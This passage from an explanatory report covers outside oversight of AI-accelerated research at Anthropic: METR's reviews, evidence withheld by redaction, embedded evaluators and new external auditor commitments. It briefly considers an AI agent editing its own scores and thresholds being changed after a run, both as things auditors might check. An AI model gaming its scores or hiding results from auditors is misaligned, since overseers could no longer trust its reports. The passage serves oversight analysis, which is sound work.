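Little of this evidence comes from outsiders. Public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

The most thorough outside checks have come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR's review covered whether the evidence supported a claim, as well as whether the company had followed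 a procedure.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

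In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

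This is the threshold problem again, with the company in the agent's position. The figure of 1.97 is so uncertain that it gives little reason to believe the true figure is below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but says it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

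Readers can't fully check METR's verdict, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

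Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the 26% estimate, verify safety practices and report incidents.

A wider commitment may bring auditors into more companies. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

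Whether the audits cover research claims will depend on what the auditors may examine. Internal controls normally concern who can do what and how a company records it. Auditors of these controls could check whether an agent can edit its scores, whether every registration has a published result, and whether anyone changed a threshold after a run. These checks don't require auditors to decide what alignment means, but they would need a broader assignment to judge whether a safety test measures the right thing. The companies also hire the auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

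With a small extension, auditors could recheck a random sample of the claims behind a safety assessment from the logs. But rechecking claims one at a time would still miss the fault in the ten safety tests, because all ten results were correct.
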